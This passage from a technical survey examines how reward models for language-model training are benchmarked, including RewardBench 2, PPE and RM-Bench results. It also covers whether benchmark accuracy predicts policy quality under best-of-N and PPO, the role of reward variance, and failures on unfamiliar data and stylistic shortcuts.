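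Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes neither result. The test can therefore compare reward models with different zero points and scales, which raw margins cannot do. For the same reason, it does not measure calibration. C would still pass both tests if its scores were ten times larger and it were severely overconfident.

### Leading results

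In Malik and colleagues' published results, a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored highest, averaging 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, but only 66.3% on precise instruction-following. The best general-purpose model used as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 79.5% but scored 89.8% in mathematics, compared with Skywork's 77.6%.

Training data seems to explain much of Skywork's success. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the paper on the V2 models, describes ordinary Bradley–Terry models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained on 26 million preference pairs. People verified some of the labels, and language models used those to curate the rest.

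By mid-2026, generative systems had caught up. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, gave a language model written evaluation procedures, checklists and tools that it could consult while judging. Their comparison from June 2026 includes these results, in per cent:

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | Generative, with tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
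| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-122B) | Generative, with tools | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| Auto-Rubric (Qwen3-32B) | Generative, with written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Generative | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |

The top two models' scores on RewardBench 2 are too close to separate. The overall score is an unweighted average of six domain scores, and three of the domains have fewer than 200 prompts, so sampling error alone is roughly one point per model. The scalar model is also much smaller and cheaper to run.

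IF-RewardBench tests how well a model ranks responses to detailed instructions. Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation on this benchmark of 0.52 for Skill-RM and 0.13 for the leading Skywork model, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Instruction-following was also Skywork's weakest domain on RewardBench 2. For prompts with many explicit constraints, a generative judge looks like the better choice.

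Papers from autumn 2026 use different sets of tests, so their overall averages are rarely comparable. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses the original RewardBench, along with RM-Bench, while *RM-OPD* (2026) averages over 16 subsets of several benchmarks. These comparisons also leave out the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so they probably understate what a generative judge can now do. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that the most accurate judge does not necessarily give the best results as a reward source in training.

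### Contamination and doubtful labels

A benchmark score means little if the reward model trained on the test items. The original RewardBench's maintainers have frozen its leaderboard and warn that many of the top models trained on unintentionally contaminated AI-generated data. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks were closely correlated for reward models they had trained themselves, but less so for other developers' models. They suggest that some developers had, in effect, optimised for the first version.

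RewardBench 2 draws about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Malik and colleagues also checked for overlap with twenty common language-model tests. But the benchmark has been public since 2025, so a model trained in 2026 may have seen its prompts. Frick and colleagues can protect the human half of PPE for longer by collecting new votes from Chatbot Arena whenever the old ones may have leaked.

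Labels written by language models can also be wrong, and in RewardBench 2 this risk is greatest in the Factuality domain. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked examples. This removes many errors, but not those that both models make. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on the finished domain, although it had earlier picked the labelled answer for every remaining item. The judging instructions were different, so the score doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, but it shows how easily a model's judgment of these items can change.

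Deliberate errors have the drawback that Frick and colleagues describe. Malik and colleagues compared ways of building the Factuality domain and found it hardest for reward models when all the wrong responses contained natural mistakes. They still included deliberate errors because natural ones alone would have left too few items. All the errors in RM-Bench's chat domain are deliberate, so a high score there may overstate how well a model catches natural mistakes.

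Some labels are disputable without being mistakes. One Safety prompt asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The response labeled correct is a refusal, so a reward model that prefers helpful instructions loses the point. Malik and colleagues left out several categories in which they expected people to disagree about what a model should do, but reasonable people could also disagree about this prompt.

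They prefer tests with right answers because human preferences are subjective. Frick and colleagues use both kinds of test, which are less interchangeable than the published correlations suggest. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between scores on RewardBench 2 and on the human half of PPE. But three of the 17 are very weak models that they trained on reversed labels, and nearly any test would rank those near the bottom. Without them, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.46. A correctness benchmark is therefore only a rough guide to which of two competent reward models better predicts people's votes.

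## Whether a higher benchmark score gives a better trained model

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score, because training a policy with every candidate would cost too much. They assume that a reward model that ranks test responses more accurately will also train a better policy. Experiments support this fairly well for best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, benchmark scores can identify bad reward models but poorly predict which of several decent ones will work best.

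### When accuracy would be enough

The assumption would hold if every score were the response's true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, a reward model that ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly by true quality achieves

$$\sin\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

of the improvement that perfect best-of-N selection would give. That is 59% at an accuracy of 70%, 81% at 80% and 95% at 90%.

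Real reward models can make systematic errors, such as overrating long responses, which a policy can learn to exploit. The benchmark's responses may also differ from those the policy writes, and most reinforcement-learning methods depend on the size of the gap between scores as well as on which response scores higher.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the standard of true quality for the other nine. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the quality gained through best-of-N (0.75) and PPO (0.64), but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The test also favoured accuracy, because randomly reversed labels are close to the independent noise in the simple case. Calibration error was almost useless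 as a predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

### Policies ranked by human votes

Frick and colleagues tested their benchmark, PPE, by having people judge the trained policies. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model wrote 16 responses. Each reward model's highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train each copy on its reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies.

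| Reward model used for training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The 44-point gap between the best and worst trained policies means that people would prefer the best over the worst about 56% of the time. Four reward models, including the largest, gave no measurable improvement. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate than its 7-billion-parameter reward model on PPE's questions with checkable answers (63% against 60%), but it trained a clearly worse policy.

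Pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted how the trained models ranked. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations, which rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models in PPE correctly had almost no relation to how well the trained model performed. Among the questions with checkable answers, mathematics was the most useful subject.

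RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the votes. Frick and colleagues had picked popular, high-scoring models from the RewardBench leaderboard, so the result applies only to differences among high-scoring models and doesn't mean that a low score is desirable.

Nine models are also too few for a precise estimate. A correlation of 0.77 from nine independent points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and categories before identifying the best. Their training method used only the order of the scores, and the reward model never scored anything the policy wrote after training began, so the experiment does not show how well PPE predicts the results of PPO.

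### Best-of-N and PPO with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on both uses. For best-of-N, they generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the selected responses' average results on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. They chose a fairly weak generator because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response mattered less.

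They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. The best-of-N and PPO columns below use different sets of tests, so their levels are not comparable.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
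| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu preference data, with or without Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row all produced about equally good policies, although their benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score of all 17 (72.9) raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5, while one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2.

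Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72, but it drops to −0.72 without the three models trained on reversed labels. For best-of-N, the correlation among the remaining 14 models is 0.66. The negative PPO figure mostly reflects the poor results of the Llama-based models, so it isn't evidence that higher accuracy itself makes PPO results worse. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench.

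#### The effect of model lineage

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage here is narrower than model family. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages, although both started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in the training that followed.

The cause is unclear. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the Tulu model's responses, so they could rank what the policy wrote at the start. The problem may come from how PPO used the size of their scores, or from responses the policy wrote later. In a separate experiment, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. A Llama-based reward model might therefore shift a Tulu policy towards Llama's style, but they did not test this. They repeated the Llama-based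 runs with a weaker KL penalty, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. That makes a mismatch between score scale and penalty less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the change was small.

The reward models trained only on Skywork data also did worse, although they were built on Tulu. Malik and colleagues attribute this to training prompts that differed from those used in PPO. Tulu's preference data also contain responses written by the Tulu model, so a lack of training on responses like the policy's could be part of the reason. There were only two such reward models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

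PPO results may look more alike than they would in practice, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several settings. A developer who trained for too long might see larger differences. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own starting model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

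### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

A policy learns from how each response's score compares with the average for its prompt. For one prompt $x$, with $\bar r(x)$ as the average score of the policy's responses, the gradient of the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, each score is close to the average and training barely changes the policy. Benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

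*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise expected quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

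#### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of response to a question, each a third of the time, and almost never writes random characters. Two reward models, F and G, score responses from −1 to 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | True quality | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| Correct but wordy | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | 0.96 | −0.5 |
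| Random characters | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Reward model F ranks all six pairs correctly. G ranks five correctly (83%), because it scores the wordy answer above the clear one. But F's reward variance over the responses the policy generates is only 0.00027, compared with 0.42 for G, because nearly all of F's range separates random characters from everything else.

If each response has its own adjustable parameter, average true quality $q$ initially rises at the rate

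$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 \left(r(y) - \bar r\right)\left(q(y) - \bar q\right).$$

The policy improves at a rate of 0.0022 under F and 0.087 under G, which is 39 times as fast. If training continued indefinitely without a KL penalty, G would lose this advantage, because F would eventually lead to the clear answer and G to the wordy one. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, however, the best policy has an average quality of 0.72 under F and 0.80 under G, because F's score differences are too small to outweigh the penalty.

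Best-of-N would give the opposite result, because F would always choose the best response available.

#### The experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the argument on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, with ArmoRM standing in for true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put every model's scores on a common scale before comparing variances. The table covers the two extremes among the trained models, along with the low-variance model and ArmoRM itself.

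| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues trained policies with RLOO and measured their true quality with the reward model ArmoRM. The perfectly accurate reward model with low reward variance raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with a learned reward model even worked better than training with ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback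 responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlations may not be typical. The experiment does show that the effect can occur in a real language model. Accuracy still matters because gains from training with an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and can reverse in longer training.

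High reward variance does not guarantee successful training either. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Its own scores rose the most during training, but true quality did not rise the most. The best reward model also differed between policies, as the theory predicts, because reward variance depends on which responses a policy tends to produce.

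#### What normalisation changes

Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, so a developer can raise reward variance without improving the reward model. GRPO rescales scores automatically by dividing by the standard deviation. With that rescaling, F and G in the example would improve the policy at almost the same initial rate, with F slightly ahead.

But if each of F's scores had a random error of about 0.02, roughly 60% of the variance GRPO scaled up would be noise. The same error would hardly affect G. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, with GRPO's normalisation, the minimum noise in the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Low variance then makes training noisier instead of slower.

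Experiments disagree on whether the trade is worthwhile. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the scores. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found the division helpful on two sets of mathematics problems, especially midway through training. The results probably differ because checkable answers have much less noise than learned scores. *GOPO* (2026) goes further than GRPO by replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks, so even a tiny gap counts. This suits a reward model like F if its small gaps are reliable.

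### Tests from late 2025 and 2026

Later experiments support the view that accuracy is insufficient, but have not produced a reliable replacement. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same Princeton group as Razin and colleagues, used 13 reward models to train four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They argue that some ranking errors are harmless. If a reward model ranks a worse response above a better one but scores both below the policy's average, training generally makes neither more likely.

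Some reward-model errors can even help training. Suppose the policy rarely produces the best response, which has a quality of 1, and often produces another with a quality of 0.8. Every other response has a quality of −1. Training on these true values can make the policy concentrate on the common response and stall there. If the reward model wrongly scores the common response −1, the policy can move straight to the best one.

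Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which ignores an error if the wrongly preferred response scores below the policy's average. In the example above, G's mistake would still count, because G gives the wordy answer 1.0, which is above the average of 0.4. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted gains in quality better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so it is not yet a dependable way to choose a reward model.

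Generative reward models with similar benchmark scores can also produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, including 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. When Gemini 3 Pro compared the reward models' written reasons with reference explanations, it judged the reasons unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices on one benchmark, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

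Lai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 between judges' ordinary accuracy and the trained policies' results. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted a choice as correct only if the judge's reason was also sound. They compared only a handful of judges, some of which they had trained to give sound reasons, so the correlation may be lower elsewhere. Developers also cannot apply this test to scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

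Good best-of-N performance doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that three types of reward model performed similarly in best-of-N, but two of them soon made the policy worse under PPO. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models trained better chat policies, and that vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than the RewardBench score. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer responses, while lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

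### What to measure on the policy's own responses

A benchmark is still a cheap way to eliminate weak reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer can sample several responses to each of a few hundred training prompts from the starting policy, and have people or a checker grade them. These samples can provide several measurements:

- **Accuracy within each prompt**, reported by category so that a good average does not hide a weak one. Wen and colleagues found that comparisons between good and middling responses were the most useful for predicting PPO results.
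- **The spread of scores within each prompt**, compared with $\beta$ and with the reward model's error. Training the reward model again with another random seed gives a rough idea of that error. If two versions disagree about the gaps between responses by as much as the gaps themselves, dividing by the standard deviation will mostly amplify noise.
- **The quality of the highest-scoring response**, compared with a random choice and with the best response in the sample. This directly measures the benefit of best-of-N.

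Evidence is mixed on whether reward models should be tested on the policy's own responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the policy's own gave poor results when used to train the policy. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses. It lowered the rank correlation between accuracy and best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64, and raised the correlation with PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65. Their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, which probably affected accuracy on all kinds of response. The choice of test responses mattered more for Razin and colleagues' models because they had been trained on different kinds of response. Reward models from different developers usually differ in both their label errors and the kinds of response they were trained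 on.

Measurements on the starting policy can also miss problems that appear only during training. The Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment would have scored highest of all 17 on a best-of-N test, yet they produced some of the worst policies. The last check is to do a short training run with each remaining candidate and have the resulting policy judged by people or by tests that do not depend on the reward model. Repeating the measurements on responses from later checkpoints can show whether the reward model still ranks responses correctly as the policy changes.

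## Accuracy on prompts and responses unlike the training data

Developers often use a reward model on text that differs from its training data (out-of-distribution text). For example, they may use a published model to score responses to their own prompts or responses from newer language models.

Suppose a reward model was trained on contractors' comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The prompts are new if it now scores summaries of news articles, the response writer is new if a newer language model writes the summaries, and the rater is new if the developers want to know which summary a doctor would prefer. Someone may also reword a summary without changing its meaning, which should hardly change the score. Most experiments change several of these things at once, so they show how much accuracy falls more clearly than why it falls.

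### New prompts and new response writers

Some reward models lose little accuracy on new kinds of prompts. Huang and colleagues trained theirs only on Reddit posts, then tested them on human comparisons of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The articles were much longer than the posts, so the researchers had to pad the rows to 2,021 tokens instead of 638. Accuracy on news was 62.7%, 66.5% and 68.6% for the models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each within half a percentage point of the same model's accuracy on Reddit.

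The Reddit validation set already differs from the training data in which policies wrote the responses, though, so it is not a clean baseline for the news results. The training data included 47 pairs of policies, the Reddit validation set 241, and the news set only seven. An easier mix of policies could therefore have offset some of the difficulty of the news articles. For the smallest model, results also varied more across random seeds on news than on Reddit, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points compared with 0.2, though the smaller news test set may account for some of that difference.

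Razin and colleagues' experiment with Pythia gives a better idea of how much accuracy a reward model loses when responses come from a new source, because the same rater, the reward model ArmoRM, supplied all the labels. On pairs written by the policy, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was about seven points less accurate than the one trained on the policy's own responses.

### New raters

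In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the preferences of new raters. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out labellers' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose comparisons were in the training data. The loss of about three points suggests that the models had learned more than the tastes of particular people. But this is an early result, and because all the labellers came from one team working to the same instructions, it is weak evidence about raters from another profession or country.

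A reward model can predict a new rater's choices better than those of the original raters. Huang and colleagues' two larger models matched GPT-3.5's choices more often than they matched people's. A language model probably chooses more consistently than a group of people does, so high agreement with an AI judge can't replace a test with new human raters.

Sometimes the prompt shows that a different person is asking. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adjust to preferences the user expresses. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 requests that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then had language models write a prompt to suit each response. For a request to define armed robbery, one prompt calls for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

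On RMGAP, the most accurate scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the response that fit what the user wanted above a single alternative 70.0% of the time and above all three 49.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. It scores 82.6% on RM-Bench, where one response is better for everyone. The two tests differ in other ways, but the result suggests current reward models are better at judging general quality than what a particular user wants. Language models wrote all the text in RMGAP, so real users' requests could give different results.

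### Moving to another preference dataset

Switching to a different preference dataset usually changes the prompts, response writers and raters all at once. Nikulkov trained an ordinary reward model on each of three public datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Tested on | Trained on Helpful-Harmless | Trained on Skywork | Trained on UltraFeedback |
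|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-Harmless | 72.2 | 61.9 | 58.1 |
| Skywork | 74.0 | 92.6 | 82.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.1 | 71.7 | 81.1 |

The model trained on Helpful-Harmless is 18.6 and 10.0 points less accurate on the other two datasets than models trained on them, which reach 92.6% and 81.1%. Its accuracy is similar on all three datasets, at 71% to 74%, only because Helpful-Harmless is harder to predict. In every transfer in the table, the model is 9 to 19 points less accurate than one trained on the target dataset. Huang and colleagues had no reward model trained on news summaries for comparison, so their model could have a similar shortfall despite its encouraging result.

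*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer in weak-to-strong training, which is meant to imitate people supervising a model more capable than themselves. A small reward model learns from the original labels on half of a dataset, then labels the other half. A larger model, the student, trains on those new labels. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama student trained on labels from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

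| Training data | Labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Original | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | Weak | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Original | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Weak | 68.9 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Original | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Weak | 70.3 | 62.7 | 76.7 |

The student that learned from weak labels on HelpSteer3 beats its teacher by 1.7 points on that dataset. But on Anthropic Helpful, which is also meant to measure helpfulness, its accuracy is 54.4%, not much better than guessing.

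Le and colleagues averaged the results of 24 transfers between datasets, covering two model families and both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Students trained on weak labels fell 6.4 points short of a model trained on the target dataset's original labels. Students trained on the source dataset's original labels fell 5.2 points short. Moving to another dataset therefore accounts for about four fifths of the shortfall, and weak labels account for the rest. Ordinary reward models have the same weakness when moved to another dataset.

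These datasets differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, Anthropic's raters simply chose between two responses, and GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback ratings. The number of training pairs ranged from about 9,000 for HelpSteer3 to 58,000 for Anthropic Helpful.

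Weak labels may do more damage when the labeller is also unfamiliar with the material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), a weak image classifier labelled pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, that it had not trained on. For 11 of them, the student model trained on those labels was less accurate than the weak classifier. Human raters who judge answers outside their expertise could cause a similar problem, but this result is only indirect evidence for that because it comes from image classification.

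### The same content in different words

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the pairs in the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes imitate ordinary noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and text converted to speech and back. Others are more artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks around the prompt and each response, or adding a random web address at the end. A few are deliberately misleading; one adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.

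They tested ten of the leading RewardBench models, seven scalar and three generative, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped substantially for all types and sizes, and fell below 50% under some of the changes. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench score might have chosen a different one if the test pairs had been worded differently.

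Ordinary paraphrases lower accuracy less than these results might suggest. Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model on HelpSteer2. Paraphrasing the prompt and responses lowered its accuracy by 5 points in the Chat and Reasoning categories, 7 in Chat Hard and 12 in Safety. The other changes together lowered it by 9 to 22 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so part of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

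Rewording only the prompt can also change the ranking. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of every prompt in RMGAP and counted how often a reward model put the four responses in the same order for all three. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so for 58% of prompts. This is a strict test, because a swap between the two worst responses counts as a failure even though it would not affect best-of-N. Such swaps do matter for RLOO and GRPO, which use every score in the group.

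### Shortcuts that stop working

A reward model learns any feature that separates preferred from rejected responses in its training pairs, including features that only tend to accompany quality. These shortcuts help until the model scores data in which their association with quality is weaker or reversed.

#### Length

Le and colleagues found that the preferred response was the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful and 56% in both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. In their three harmlessness datasets, it was longer in 43%, 38% and 34% of pairs, probably because a short refusal is often the safer answer.

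In Anthropic Helpful, the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs. A reward model that learned this pattern exactly would add $\ln(0.59/0.41) \approx 0.36$ to the score of the longer response in each pair. If the better response earned only 0.20 more for its content, it would score 0.16 lower overall whenever it was shorter. The model would therefore rank close pairs like this correctly only when the preferred response was longer, which is the case in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, one of the harmlessness datasets.

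Length is unlikely to explain every failed transfer. Longer responses win about equally often in HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, yet transfer between those two is the worst in Le and colleagues' table of Llama results.

Liu and colleagues used RM-Bench's three response styles to test how style affects reward models' accuracy. When both responses had the same style, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 74.7% of pairs correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.0% when the better response had the more elaborate style and fell to 46.6% when the worse one did. On these hard pairs, accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The styles differ greatly in length, with concise chat responses averaging 40 tokens and detailed ones at least 350. But some comparisons also add Markdown, so the accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of length.

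A reward model can also be biased against elaborate responses. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu and colleagues tested as a reward model, preferred the better response 57.5% of the time when that response was more elaborate and 69.4% of the time when the worse response was more elaborate.

These styles reduce the accuracy of newer models much less. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 92.8% across the easy, normal and hard settings of RM-Bench, so its hard accuracy must be at least 78%, even if it scored 100% on the other two.

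#### Formatting

Wu and colleagues found that formatting unintentionally reveals the correct solution in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Every correct solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one gives it under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the two formats and left the reasoning and answers unchanged, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen close to zero, so this one was still using the mathematics. But its original score overstated how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

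#### Agreement with the user

If raters tend to prefer answers that match their own opinions, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, which is a poor guide to quality when the user is mistaken. There is much less evidence of this bias in scalar reward models than of biases toward length or formatting. Nadaf's direct test used only two pairs, and Skywork gave lower scores to the more sycophantic versions. Two pairs are too few to show whether reward models in general have the bias.

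A developer can measure it by scoring the same two answers under two versions of a question. One version might be "What is the capital of Australia?" and the other might add "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney". If $x$ is the neutral prompt and $x'$ the one with the mistaken opinion, the effect of the opinion is

$$\left[r(x', \text{Sydney}) - r(x', \text{Canberra})\right] - \left[r(x, \text{Sydney}) - r(x, \text{Canberra})\right].$$

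Each bracket compares two answers to one prompt, so the arbitrary zero points cancel. A positive result means the user's mistake raised the wrong answer's score relative to the right one's.

### Margins and coverage

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a more general account of when a reward model will rank new pairs correctly. It assumes that every response has a true score and that training estimates it with some error. A pair keeps its correct order whenever the error in the score gap is smaller than the true gap. Accuracy therefore depends on how large the true gaps are (the paper's "margin") and how well the training comparisons determine the gaps in the test pairs (its "connectivity").

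To define connectivity, take any two scoring functions $f$ and $g$ that the reward model could learn. Write $\Delta f$ for the gap that $f$ gives to a pair of responses. Then

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the two functions differ on the training comparisons, and the denominator measures how much they differ on the test responses to the same prompt. When $\lambda$ is low, two functions can be almost identical on the training comparisons and still rank the test responses differently.

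Suppose every training pair contains a polite and a rude response of equal length. One reward function scores only politeness, and another scores politeness and length. Both give the same score gap on every training pair, so no amount of such data could distinguish them, but they may disagree completely on test pairs that differ in length. Shortcuts can survive training for the same reason. If length and quality nearly always go together in the training pairs, we cannot tell from the comparisons which one the raters cared about.

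The paper's guarantee combines both quantities. For any threshold $k > 0$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P(\text{true gap} \ge k) - \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda},$$

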